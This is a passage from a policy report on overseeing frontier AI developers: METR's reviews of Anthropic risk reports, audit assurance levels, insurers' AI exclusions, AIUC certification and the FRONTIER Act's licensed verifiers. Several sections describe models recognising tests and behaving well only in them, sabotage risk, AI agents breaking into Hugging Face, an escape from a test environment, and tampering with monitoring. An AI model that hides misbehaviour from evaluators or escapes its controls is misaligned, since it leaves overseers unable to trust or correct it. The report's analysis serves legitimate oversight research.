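| November 9 | Claude Mythos 5.2, before release | Access to the model and some information from Anthropic | Could review and edit METR's draft |

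The October review covered misalignment, where a model acts in ways its developer did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their own conclusions. They call their review relatively lightweight and expect different terms in future. Still, a veto is worrying even if a company never uses it. If companies can block bad reviews, the published ones will look better than the full set, as the published bias audits in New York probably do.

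Other developers have also given METR access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the risk from AI agents that the companies use internally. On the day OpenAI published its own account of the break-in at Hugging Face, METR released a brief investigation of how the agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together. A plaintiff might have waited years to get that information. In October, METR reported gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring, and OpenAI then expanded the monitoring.

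### What a clean test result can't rule out

A reviewer with full access would still face technical limits. Tests only sample a model's behaviour, so they can reveal a danger but can't rule one out. A model that misbehaves once in every 1,000 tasks would still have about a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 realistic trials without misbehaving. At a million tasks a day, it would misbehave about 1,000 times a day.

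A determined person can also find problems that routine tests miss. METR reports that one of its employees spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems, finishing in March 2026, and found several new vulnerabilities. Testing a model also does not show that its safeguards are working. According to a security commentator's reading of the August risk report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, a filter that screens for dangerous content. The same commentary reports that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had become saturated, meaning that models did too well on them for the tests to measure improvement. This may be why so much of the argument came to depend on surveys and growth rates.

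Models may also recognise that they are in a test. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage its users' work or the company's. According to a summary by PulseAugur, the reviewers worried that the model's awareness of being tested had weakened the evidence about its behaviour. The effect could be large. If a model misbehaves in 1% of real tasks but recognises 90% of tests and behaves perfectly in those, it will fail only about one test in 1,000. A reviewer who ran 1,000 tests would have a 37% chance of seeing no failures. If the model never recognised tests, the reviewer would expect to see about ten.

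Results also go out of date quickly. METR (2026) published its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 on September 1. It had written up its observations on the successor, Mythos 5.2, by September 23, but METR (2026) published these only on November 9, 47 days later. By then, METR was referring readers to its newer and better-informed assessment from November 5. The four-company pilot covered the month to March 16, and its results came out on May 19, about nine weeks later. If Anthropic really is improving its models twice as fast as before, it now makes as much progress in nine weeks as it used to make in 18.

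The last limit is that Anthropic itself wrote the early-warning threshold and made the first judgment about whether it had crossed it. A reviewer could dispute that judgment, but the same measurements would have looked reassuring if the company had set the threshold at a threefold speed-up. Gujarat's factories, by contrast, could not choose their own pollution limits.

### Four levels of assurance

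An outside audit of a developer can mean two weeks of sending prompts to one model or a year of examining the whole company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposed grading audits so that readers could tell the difference. Brundage leads the work at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). The nearly 50 contributors include Weil, Trout and several METR staff, so some work for organisations that would carry out such audits or use them to sell insurance.

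| Level | Length | Evidence the auditor needs | What the audit could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Access to several versions of a model, with safety filters on and off; some internal documents; interviews with key staff | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Months | Partial access to the model's internals; training and test logs; records of safety decisions and past incidents; interviews across the company | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
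| 3, high | Several years | Full access to all models; continuous monitoring; detailed computing records; authority to examine anything | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; inspection of hardware; surprise visits; several independent audit teams | Entirely new ways of cheating |

The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor has to trust the company. At level 1, the auditor takes most of the company's statements at face value. Cruise's regulators were in roughly this position the morning after the accident. At level 2, the auditor repeats some of the company's tests and checks that the model it examined is the one customers use. Only the top two levels are meant to catch a company that is lying.

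Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine whole companies, because an accurate finding about one model can give a misleading picture of its developer. The public model may be well controlled while staff use a stronger one with wider permissions. The public model may also have excellent filters, but these don't help if someone steals the underlying model and runs it without them. Thieves have already taken AI research secrets from at least two frontier developers.

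The proposal describes METR's review of an Anthropic sabotage report as one of the first level 1 audits. In its timeline, level 2 would become practical by mid-2026. Level 3 might follow in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, if large investments were made soon. METR's November assessment was somewhere between levels 1 and 2. It took months and drew on interviews and extensive internal data, but it covered only one kind of risk, and the reviewers did not work directly with the unreleased models.

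### How many people can do this work?

Nobody seems to have counted the people qualified to audit a frontier developer. Brundage and colleagues recommend that companies, donors, investors and insurers pay for regular public estimates of audit capacity. They also estimate, with very high uncertainty, that a level 1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more. Levels 3 and 4 could cost several million dollars a year.

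These sums are small for a frontier developer. The number of people needed may be manageable too. METR's November assessment took two and a half people eleven weeks, or just over half a year of one person's work. The AVERI proposal covers four kinds of risk: misuse, unintended behaviour, weak information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on AI. Reviewing each kind at five developers every three months, with similar effort per review, would take 40 to 50 full-time specialists. By comparison, INPO employs about 375 people to inspect the American nuclear industry.

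Independent specialists will be harder to find. Many experts on frontier AI own shares in the companies they would be auditing, and excluding all of them could leave too few auditors. Audit firms have a similar problem, because rules in other fields often treat an auditor's independence as threatened if one client provides more than 10% or 15% of the firm's fees. A firm following the 15% rule would need at least seven equally large clients, and there may not be seven frontier developers. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the limit might have to be higher for AI, or that firms could take on other kinds of work.

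METR raises money from donors to avoid depending on fees. It says that by August 2026 it had secured commitments of around $71 million over six months. That would pay for dozens of level 2 audits, but donors may not want to subsidise the inspection of very rich companies indefinitely.

Audits of this kind are too expensive to extend to the thousands of businesses that use AI but don't develop it. Even a level 1 audit costs more than 400 times what the average American company paid for a cyber insurance policy in 2020. These businesses will have to rely on someone else's audit of the underlying model, which can't show whether they have set it up safely.

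### More than theatre, but by invitation

METR's reviews were more than a formality because the reviewers publicly criticized what they found. They called the February report's evidence inadequate, and they disputed the August report's position on the threshold after comparing the public wording with the private figures. The right to disclose redactions was also valuable, because readers of the November assessment at least know that most of the best evidence is missing.

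There are also signs that companies acted on the criticism. After the May review, METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version of its February report. OpenAI extended its monitoring, and Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold, though perhaps not because of METR. But none of these reviews gave METR the power to stop a release, and no developer is known to have lost a sale or its insurance cover because of a published finding.

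Because METR does not depend on fees, it avoids the main problem that Duflo and colleagues found in Gujarat, but it still depends on developers for access. They also give METR free model use for its wider research, so it could lose more than a single review if it fell out with one of them. Gujarat's factories had to admit an auditor even if they disliked the last report, whereas Anthropic can decline the next review or offer it on worse terms.

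Brundage and colleagues suggest ways to reduce this dependence. Auditors could use standard contracts, so a company couldn't shop around for lenient terms. The company's board, and in some cases a regulator, would receive the full report, and an arbitrator would settle disputes about redactions. An official body could have a second auditor repeat some of the work with the same access, as engineers did in Gujarat. Someone other than METR and Anthropic could then check the redacted evidence without showing it to competitors.

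More access would create a security risk, because anyone who stole an auditor's files could learn the secrets of several developers at once. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other, they probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. AVERI's proposal would keep the most sensitive material on the developer's premises or on monitored devices.

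None of these arrangements would apply to a developer that refuses to be audited. Companies that expect a bad review have the most reason to refuse, so unless the law makes reviews compulsory, they will tend to cover the developers that need them least.

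## Insurers and AI in 2025 and 2026: exclusions, silent cover and certified agents

METR can review a frontier developer only if the developer agrees. An insurer has more leverage because it can refuse to cover a company that won't let anyone check its AI. A few specialist insurers have begun to use that leverage. Many of the largest American insurers have instead asked state regulators to let them exclude AI from their ordinary business policies.

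### What the exclusions remove

Most American businesses carry commercial general liability insurance. It pays when a company's products or work injure someone or damage property, and also covers "personal and advertising injury", such as libel. Insurers usually base these policies on standard wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which belongs to the data company Verisk.

Since January 2026, ISO has offered three optional exclusions for generative AI (Jergler, 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*). The broadest removes cover for injury, property damage and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI. A second removes cover only for advertising injury, and a third applies to cover for products and completed work.

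"Arising out of" can describe a very loose connection. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) gives the example of a contractor who uses AI for one estimate on an otherwise conventional job. If the estimate contributes to a later accident, the insurer could refuse the claim.

The ISO wording has limits because it defines generative AI as a system that is trained on data and can create content or responses. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) describes a factory vision system that wrongly passes thousands of defective products. To exclude the resulting claims, an insurer might have to argue that a pass-or-fail signal is a "response".

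The insurer W. R. Berkley wrote a much wider exclusion. *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from the insurance agents' trade association Big "I", quotes it as applying to "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development" of AI by anyone. If a shelf fell on a customer in a shop and the customer's lawyer alleged that the manufacturer had used AI to design it, the shop could lose its cover for the claim, even if the allegation were false and the shop had never used AI.

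CSIS warns that a company could lose its insurance coverage just because a lawyer mentions AI in a complaint. But a lawyer for an injured customer usually wants the insurer to pay, so they have a reason not to mention AI. If lawyers leave it out, courts and insurers would learn less about the harm AI causes, much as insurers learned less about data breaches when lawyers discouraged written reports.

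ISO may soon offer exclusions for AI agents too. Verisk confirmed on July 10, 2026, that ISO was working on them, 11 days before OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. CSIS describes ISO as drafting these exclusions in one place and weighing them in another, so how far the work has got is unclear.

### How many policies exclude AI?

Insurers generally have to file new policy wording with a state before using it there. CSIS counted the insurers that filed AI exclusions, and the news outlet The Information reported how often states approved them. Big "I"'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* summarises an analysis by Insuraviews, a company that tracks filings. Rosanes reports a later count by Trades Coverage, which sells insurance to contractors.

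| Count | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance groups that filed AI exclusions (CSIS) | 2026 | More than 60 |
| Share of large insurers' requests that states approved (The Information) | To April 2026 | More than 80% |
| Share of AI exclusion filings that states approved or rejected (Insuraviews) | January 1 to April 21, 2026 | Over 41% approved, under 1% rejected |
| State filing records (Trades Coverage) | To July 31, 2026 | 4,078, of which 2,369 were in force |
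| Policies that contain an AI exclusion | | Unknown |

The two approval rates cover different sets of filings, and many of those in the Insuraviews analysis were probably still awaiting a decision, so the rates need not conflict. If all the filings neither approved nor rejected were still pending, states had approved about 98% of those they had decided. When regulators objected, it was mainly because the wording was too broad or didn't define generative AI properly.

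None of these figures shows how many businesses have lost cover, because an insurer that files one form in 40 states can create 40 records without adding the form to any policy. Filing records are easy to mistake for policies. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) refers to policies in its headline but cites the same 2,369 filing records.

An insurer with permission to use an exclusion may never use it. AIG has said it has no current plans to apply its own. Big "I" calls an approved form a "back-pocket tool", which an insurer might add only to the policies of customers that look risky. Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO exclusions at Verisk, told Jergler in July that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them.

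Some exclusions began taking effect as early as January, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. But competition may slow their spread, because customers can look for an insurer that doesn't insist on them. Brokers are also resisting the broadest exclusions. In October the chief executive of Marsh, a large insurance broker, warned that these could create "real confusion and uncertainty", as Saini (2026) reports in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*.

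About 40% of the AI exclusions insurers filed were for umbrella and excess policies, which pay only after a claim has used up the limit of an ordinary policy. Insurers therefore seem most worried about very large claims, which customers are least able to pay themselves.

### Cover that nobody priced

An ordinary policy may provide silent cover for AI until the insurer adds an exclusion. The law firm Jones Day (2026) notes that cyber or property insurance may pay when an AI logistics system fails and disrupts a company's supply chain.

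Silent cover gives businesses little reason to use AI carefully. A shop pays the same premium whether its AI agent can only answer questions or can also send refunds. In the opening example, a flat price like this led a firm to drop its precautions. Zhu (2026), in *Insurance of Agentic AI*, argues that insurers should ask what an agent may do without a person's approval, since the same model is much riskier in a payment system than as a drafting tool. But a 2025 survey by the Lloyd's Market Association, whose members insure risks through Lloyd's of London, found that underwriters collected little data on how customers used AI.

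Trout, Koyejo and colleagues estimated in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (July 2026) that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in silent cover. Rosanes reports in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that most of it is in policies for general liability, cyber risks, technology companies' professional mistakes, and company directors' liability.

Press accounts repeat the report's 90% figure but don't give the method behind it. Any such estimate depends on assumptions about how much harm agents will cause and which policies would pay, and insurers have little data on either. A high figure is plausible, because few policies name AI agents and the specialist market is tiny. But a percentage doesn't show how much money is at stake. Insurers could easily absorb $50 million a year in unpriced losses from agents, but $50 billion would be a serious problem.

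The report also describes a hypothetical severe AI event that causes about $100 billion in direct losses. Those losses would equal about 9% of the $1.1 trillion of capital behind American property and casualty insurance, so the industry as a whole could survive them, but insurers with many affected customers might not.

The report's 37 authors include Weil, Brundage, and researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI. They also include founders of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which insures AI agents and employs Trout. Rosanes notes that some in the industry think the warnings may be overstated, because AIUC has a commercial interest in the growth of specialist AI cover. The report acknowledges this criticism, and AIUC stands to gain if businesses decide their existing policies are unreliable.

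There is good reason to doubt those policies, though. In February 2026 a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 of Meta's insurers had no duty to defend it against thousands of claims over social media addiction. The case shows that a company can discover only after it is sued that its insurers won't defend it, though it did not involve generative AI. Coverage for AI agents is similarly uncertain. If a cyber policy covers the acts of a "user", defined as an employee or contractor, it may not cover those of a rogue AI agent.

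To deal with silent cyber cover, Lloyd's began in 2020 to require its insurers to state whether each policy covered or excluded cyber losses. Trout and colleagues recommend the same rule for AI. It would probably lead to more exclusions at first, but customers would know whether their policies covered AI losses.

### Nine tests of insurability

Insurers often judge a new risk by nine criteria that Baruch Berliner, an actuary at Swiss Re, published in 1982. Five concern the losses: whether they occur at random, how large the worst could be, how large the average is, how often they happen, and how much more the customer knows than the insurer. Two are whether insurers can charge enough and whether they can offer high enough limits. The last two are whether the cover is legal and whether it is consistent with public policy.

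The Geneva Association (2025), the insurance industry's think tank, applied these criteria to generative AI. Its summary singles out failures on three of them: the maximum possible loss, the average loss and the customer's information advantage. CSIS lists the same three in one place, but elsewhere replaces the average loss with loss frequency. The Geneva Association itself judges frequency less harshly, and expects AI losses to become common enough in the medium term for insurers to study.

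The worst loss is too large for insurers because customers' losses are correlated. A policy limit caps what an insurer pays one customer, but it doesn't help much if a flaw in a popular model makes thousands of customers claim at once.

The average AI loss is hard to estimate because losses vary so much. CSIS cites a Canadian tribunal's award of 812 Canadian dollars against Air Canada for its chatbot's bad advice, and Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. It attributes both to AI confidently generating false content, but Anthropic's case was about pirated books. A wide range of losses doesn't make a risk uninsurable. Insurers cover fires that scorch a kitchen and fires that destroy a refinery because they know roughly how often each happens, but they don't yet know how often small and large AI losses happen.

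The information advantage leads to adverse selection. The Geneva Association surveyed 600 corporate insurance buyers in six countries and found that companies that had already had serious AI incidents tended to be more interested in cover. Some may have learned from experience, but an insurer that can't tell which ones have fixed their problems will have to charge them all more.

The Geneva Association calls its ratings subjective, and insurers may still be able to cover a risk that fails the test. Some failures are also easier for insurers to fix than others. Audits can reduce the customer's information advantage, and claims data will eventually show what an average loss costs. But neither would limit the damage from a flaw in a model that thousands of customers share.

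Older AI systems with narrow tasks do better on the same criteria. The reinsurer Munich Re has insured their performance since 2018. For example, it might agree with a bank that a fraud detector should catch 95% of fraudulent payments, and pay if the detector catches fewer. The bank and the insurer can both measure the detector's performance, but they can't easily measure a general-purpose agent's.

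### What frontier developers can buy

In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had secured up to $300 million in cover for emerging AI risks. Anthropic's copyright settlement cost five times as much, and CSIS says Anthropic is paying it from its own funds. A policy like OpenAI's might not cover a copyright case at all, but the comparison shows that a single settlement can far exceed the insurance a leading developer has managed to buy.

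Insurers have much more money than this. Trout estimates that they could cover $20 billion for one company, and $300 million is only 1.5% of that. Kevin Kalinich of Aon, the broker that arranged OpenAI's cover, says insurers don't yet have enough capacity for frontier developers. Capacity is the capital insurers are willing to commit to a risk, so the shortage probably reflects how little they know about these companies.

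Even $300 million of cover could give an insurer a reason to inspect a developer. If there is a 2% chance each year of a claim for the full amount, the insurer expects to pay $6 million a year. An audit that cut the chance to 1% would reduce that by $3 million, and Brundage and colleagues estimate that a moderately thorough audit costs $1 million or more. But the insurer would have no financial reason to care whether the harm was $300 million or $300 billion, because it would pay the same either way.

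Another option is a captive, an insurance company owned by the business it insures. OpenAI and Anthropic have each reportedly considered one, and Microsoft, Meta and Google already use captives for some of their risks. If a developer puts $500 million into a captive and then owes $200 million in damages, the captive pays, but the developer's group as a whole is still $200 million poorer. If the developer owes $2 billion, the captive can pay only a quarter of it.

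A captive may save tax, and it ensures some money is set aside for claims. It doesn't create moral hazard in the usual way, because the developer still bears its own losses. But a captive adds no outside money and gives nobody outside the company a reason to check its safety, unless it buys reinsurance. The reinsurer then has money at stake and can demand information before agreeing to provide cover.

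### One company's standard, certificate and policy

AIUC has made the clearest attempt to join liability, assurance and insurance for AI. *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025) describes its three linked products: a standard for AI agents called AIUC-1, audits against that standard, and insurance for harm the agents cause. AIUC launched in July 2025 with $15 million from investors, including a co-founder of Anthropic. One of AIUC's founders was previously METR's chief operating officer.

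A company that sells an AI agent must first meet the standard's requirements, of which there are about 50, according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), a summary of an interview with AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist. Auditors then try to make the agent invent facts, leak data or do something dangerous. If the agent passes, the company can get a certificate, which AIUC requires before it will provide cover. Outside evaluators repeat the tests every quarter. AIUC says safer agents should get better insurance terms, and it offers up to $50 million of cover per customer.

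ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices and voice agents, became a named policyholder in February 2026. Its policy covers data leaks and financial losses from hallucinations, false statements an AI presents as fact. For example, such a policy might cover the loss if a voice agent promised a refund the seller didn't owe.

The design addresses several problems from the earlier cases. Many cyber insurers relied on customers' answers on a form, while AIUC requires tests of the product itself. Quarterly re-tests also suit software that changes quickly, although a company that updated its agent the day after a test could run the new version for almost three months before it was tested.

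No one yet knows whether certification reduces losses. No public data seem to show that certified agents cause less harm than others, and the ElevenLabs policy is only ten months old. A useful comparison would need many more customers. If 5% of uncertified agents led to a serious claim each year and certification halved that rate, an insurer would have to follow about 900 certified and 900 uncertified agents for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Even then, the difference might arise because careful companies are more likely to seek certification, rather than because of anything the standard made them do.

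AIUC also has a stake in every part of the arrangement, since it wrote the standard, offers the certificate and sells the cover. A strict standard might reduce claims, but it would also leave AIUC with fewer customers. TBPN Digest reports that AIUC modelled its standard partly on Moody's ratings. That is a poor precedent, because Moody's gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that failed in the 2008 financial crisis.

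Weil's argument about Underwriters Laboratories gives some reason for a more favourable view, because AIUC, like the fire insurers that backed the laboratory, can lose money if it certifies something dangerous. The strength of this incentive depends on who bears the losses. Established insurers back AIUC's policies, and if they pay most of the claims, AIUC could profit from selling many policies even if it certifies carelessly. Those insurers would then need to check the standard themselves.

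Ordinary mistakes by AI agents, such as giving wrong prices or leaking customer records, could lead to claims fairly often, and those claims may soon test AIUC's judgment. Rare disasters are a much harder test, and $50 million would cover little of the damage.

Other specialist insurers offer similar or lower limits. Armilla, which sells policies backed by insurers at Lloyd's, covers up to $25 million for hallucinations and AI that performs badly. AXA XL added generative AI to some of its cyber policies in 2024, but only for companies that develop or deploy their own models. A small business that uses ChatGPT would not qualify, although such customers are the least able to inspect the model or absorb a large loss.

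### Are insurers retreating?

CSIS argues that insurance has become the most important regulator of American AI deployment and that insurers are "regulating by withdrawal". In its view, many businesses treat an activity they can't insure as if it were illegal, so exclusions could slow AI adoption more than any law. Its proposed remedies include licensed private verifiers, which could give insurers the information they lack. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed and promotes the idea of licensed verifiers, funded the CSIS report. This doesn't make the argument wrong, but Fathom benefits if readers conclude that insurers need verifiers.

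Abraham and Sharkey, two American insurance law scholars, take the opposite view. CSIS quotes their prediction that worries about insuring AI will turn out to be "either exaggerated or unwarranted". They note that some insurers already pay AI claims under ordinary policies, and they expect a specialist market to develop as it did for cyber risk. The new policies from AIUC, Armilla and others support their view, as does the insurer CFC's addition of explicit AI cover to seven of its product lines in June 2026.

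CSIS cites a table that compares 14 AI risks with eight kinds of business insurance and marks about 80% of the 112 combinations as excluded. That figure is weaker evidence of a gap in cover than it seems, because a company needs only one policy to cover each risk. If exactly one kind of policy covered each risk, the company could insure all 14, yet the table would still show 98 combinations, or 88%, as excluded. The table is better evidence that a business may need several policies, and CSIS notes that some AI risks have no cover in any of them.

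Frontier developers are also an obvious exception to the claim that uninsurable activities are effectively prohibited. OpenAI has kept releasing models despite having far less insurance than it might need. Small businesses may be more cautious if their customers or lenders demand proof of insurance, but many could keep using AI without realising that their policy no longer covers it. In a survey that Rosanes cites, 38% of contractors reported a measurable business effect from AI in 2026, up from 17% in 2025. Insurers were filing exclusions for much of that time, though few of these exclusions may have reached contractors' policies yet.

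Abraham and Sharkey are probably right that businesses will be able to buy cover for common AI mistakes. Insurers can learn from frequent claims, and more than two-thirds of the buyers in the Geneva Association's survey said they would pay at least 10% more for explicit AI cover. But the cyber market took about 20 years to mature, and it was profitable long before insurers became good at telling careful customers from careless ones. Rosanes also points out that businesses could buy separate cyber policies when ISO removed cyber risk from general liability cover. No insurer yet sells contractors replacement AI cover through the ordinary state-approved market. CSIS's worry is therefore more convincing for the next few years, and for losses much larger than the limits on today's specialist policies.

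Withdrawal is not necessarily bad for safety, however. A business that loses silent cover has to pay for its own AI mistakes, so it has more reason to prevent them if it has enough money to lose. If a business can't pay, its victims bear the cost. An insurer that excludes AI harm also has no reason to find out which safeguards work, because it won't pay for the harm.

Insuraviews expects some insurers to add exceptions to their blanket exclusions for AI use that customers disclose and auditors can check. A business could then regain its cover by showing that it uses AI safely, which would give it a reason to improve without making it give up AI. Insurers would need auditors they trusted.

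## Licensed private verifiers: the FRONTIER Act and state laws

Insurers that cover AI need someone they trust to check it, and so do governments that lack the expertise to check it themselves. One popular proposal is for governments to license private verifiers, then require or encourage AI developers to hire them. American bills call these verifiers independent verification organizations (IVOs). The most ambitious of these bills is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House of Representatives on July 23, 2026.

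### The case for private verifiers

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, call their version of the idea "regulatory markets". The government decides how much risk is acceptable, and licensed private regulators compete to find the best way to keep companies within that limit. For instance, a government might decide that delivery drones may injure no more than one person in every ten million flights. One private regulator might write rules for the drones' software, and another might monitor every flight. Each drone company would have to hire one of them, and a regulator would lose its licence if its clients' drones injured too many people.

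Hadfield and Clark argue that legislators don't know enough to turn the public's demands into technical rules, while companies that regulate themselves don't answer to the public. Private regulators would answer to the government for results but could change their methods as quickly as the technology changes.

Licensing private regulators works best when the government can measure their results. It could count injuries from drones, for example, but AI catastrophes would be too rare to show how well a regulator is doing. The government would have to judge the regulator's methods instead, which is harder.

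Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, would make certification voluntary and reward certified developers with protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. A rule that protects a firm from some or all liability if it meets a stated condition is called a safe harbour. This one appeals to developers because they would know in advance which precautions were enough, instead of finding out from a jury years later. According to Weil, Ball compares the arrangement to bank supervision, and the nonprofit Fathom has turned it into model legislation for states.

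The FRONTIER Act takes a different approach. It would make verification compulsory for the largest developers and give them no safe harbour in return.

### Who has to hire a verifier

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) sorts developers into three tiers. The revenue and spending figures cover the previous three years and include affiliated companies.

| Tier | Threshold | Main duties |
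|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has started training a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development | Also publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year |
| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion on AI development | Also hire a licensed verifier |

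The government could raise these thresholds but not lower them. If a new company built an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the computing power, the company could fall outside the law until Congress amended it.

The yearly auditor checks whether a developer follows its own safety framework, and a developer that had promised little could easily pass. The licensed verifier judges whether the framework and the developer's precautions are good enough. The Commerce Department would also set minimum requirements for frameworks, so developers would not be completely free to write their own rules, as Anthropic was when it set its threshold for AI-accelerated research.

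The bill is stricter about how developers pay auditors than about how they pay verifiers. A developer and its auditor cannot have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the audit's result. For verifiers, the bill requires a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, to write rules on conflicts of interest and disclosure of funding. The developer would still choose its verifier.

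A verifier would have a right of access to unredacted records, staff and systems, including those for models that the developer uses only internally. The developer could impose reasonable security rules, but the verifier would have to report any important limits on what it saw.

At least every six months, the verifier would send a report to the government and the developer at the same time. This would prevent a developer from blocking a bad review, as Anthropic could have done with METR's October review. The developer would have 14 days to explain what it planned to do about any problems, and the verifier would then have seven days to say whether the plan was adequate. The developer would publish a redacted version of the report within 30 days of receiving it, and federal or state officials could challenge the redactions.

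The first six-monthly report might not arrive until two years after the bill became law, even if licensing took no time. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers would have up to a year after the first suitable verifier was licensed to hire one.

### What a bad report would change

A very large developer that failed to hire a verifier, denied it access or misled the government about its response could face fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. But the bill doesn't expressly require the developer to fix what the verifier finds. The developer must describe what it has done or intends to do in response, and the Under Secretary may write rules that require some corrections. Without such rules, a developer could publish a critical report and continue as before, as a New York employer can after an unfavorable bias audit.

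The bill is much tougher when a verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk. The verifier would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could order the developer to stop training or using the model. A first order could last up to 45 days, and later orders could last 90 days at a time. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. METR has no comparable way to make a developer act on its findings. But the decision to issue an order would belong to the Secretary, a member of the president's cabinet who might not want to stop a leading American company.

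The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Harm that a chatbot does to one user at a time would not count, however many users it harmed. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face would also do far too little damage to count, but developers would have to report any loss of control over a model within 72 hours of learning about it. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Erin Houchin, a Republican co-sponsor, cited that week's escape from a test environment as a reason for the bill.

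The standard that verifiers would apply is loose. A developer's precautions are acceptable if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model is expected to bring $50 billion of benefits but has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. It passes, because the expected loss is only $10 billion. A $1 billion safeguard that halved the chance of disaster would be worth buying, since it would save an expected $5 billion, but the standard would not require it.

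A court deciding whether the developer was negligent would ask about the safeguard itself, as the court in 1932 asked about the tugboat's radio. A developer could therefore satisfy its verifier and still be found negligent. The standard also requires an estimate of the model's benefits, which the developer has an incentive to exaggerate.

### Would verifiers be lenient?

Under the bill, developers would choose and pay their verifiers, so Weil expects verifiers to be lenient, as the credit rating agencies were before 2008.

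Supporters reply that a lenient verifier would lose its licence. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would have to revoke the licence of a verifier that submitted a misleading plan for its work, departed from the plan in an important way, lost its independence from the industry, used obsolete methods or broke its other duties. A verifier would also lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out not to meet the standard, unless the verifier had warned about the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer didn't make. This last rule is good because it gives verifiers a reason to put unwelcome findings in writing, unlike lawyers for hacked companies, who have a reason to keep such findings out of writing.

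The threat of losing a licence deters leniency only if a lenient verifier is likely enough to get caught. Suppose a verifier has three clients, each worth $10 million in future profits. A harsh report has a 50% chance of driving a client away, so it costs the verifier $5 million on average. A lenient report keeps the client but risks the licence, which is worth $30 million. Leniency pays unless the chance of losing the licence is more than one in six. New York City's staff missed most of the problems in published bias audits, and a licensing office that did no better would not deter this verifier.

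Weil argues that a government able to catch lenient verifiers would have the expertise it was assumed to lack, which would remove much of the reason for using verifiers. The FRONTIER Act gives this argument some support. Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary must find that every part of the applicant's plan is adequate to ensure that the models the applicant assesses meet the standard. Panels of experts could advise the Under Secretary, but nobody can make such a finding without knowing which safety tests work.

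Still, checking a sample of reports takes fewer experts than assessing every developer. In the Gujarat experiment, engineers repeated only a fifth of the auditors' readings. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary order a new assessment at any time to reproduce or validate a verifier's findings. If the Under Secretary often gave this job to a second verifier, the first would have to worry that the second's findings might contradict its own.

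But the FRONTIER Act doesn't include the random assignment, pooled payment or accuracy bonuses used in the Gujarat experiment. It relies mainly on licensing and independence rules, which had not kept Gujarat's auditors honest before the experiment. The reply that licensing would keep verifiers honest is therefore weak for the bill as introduced.

Congress could strengthen the bill by having the Under Secretary assign verifiers and pay them from a common pool. The bill already makes large developers pay a yearly registration fee, so the money would be easy to collect. Developers could no longer choose their verifiers, which would reduce the competition that Hadfield and Clark hoped would improve verifiers' methods. With only a handful of very large developers, though, that competition might be weak anyway, and a verifier that lost one client could lose a third of its income.

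The bill also gives employees no new protection from being fired for reporting something the verifier doesn't know. An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act of June 2026, protected whistleblowers across the whole industry. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* points out that the FRONTIER Act drops this protection, even though it creates a confidential channel for anyone, including employees, to report incidents.

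### State laws and the fight over federal preemption

Connecticut has gone furthest with licensed verifiers. Its broad 2026 AI law, Public Act 26-100, sets up a multiyear pilot in which the state's consumer protection department may approve up to five verifiers. Weil says a certificate from one of them would help a company in court but not fully protect it. The technology trade group CCIA asked the governor to veto the law, warning that it would help fragment regulation, but he signed it.

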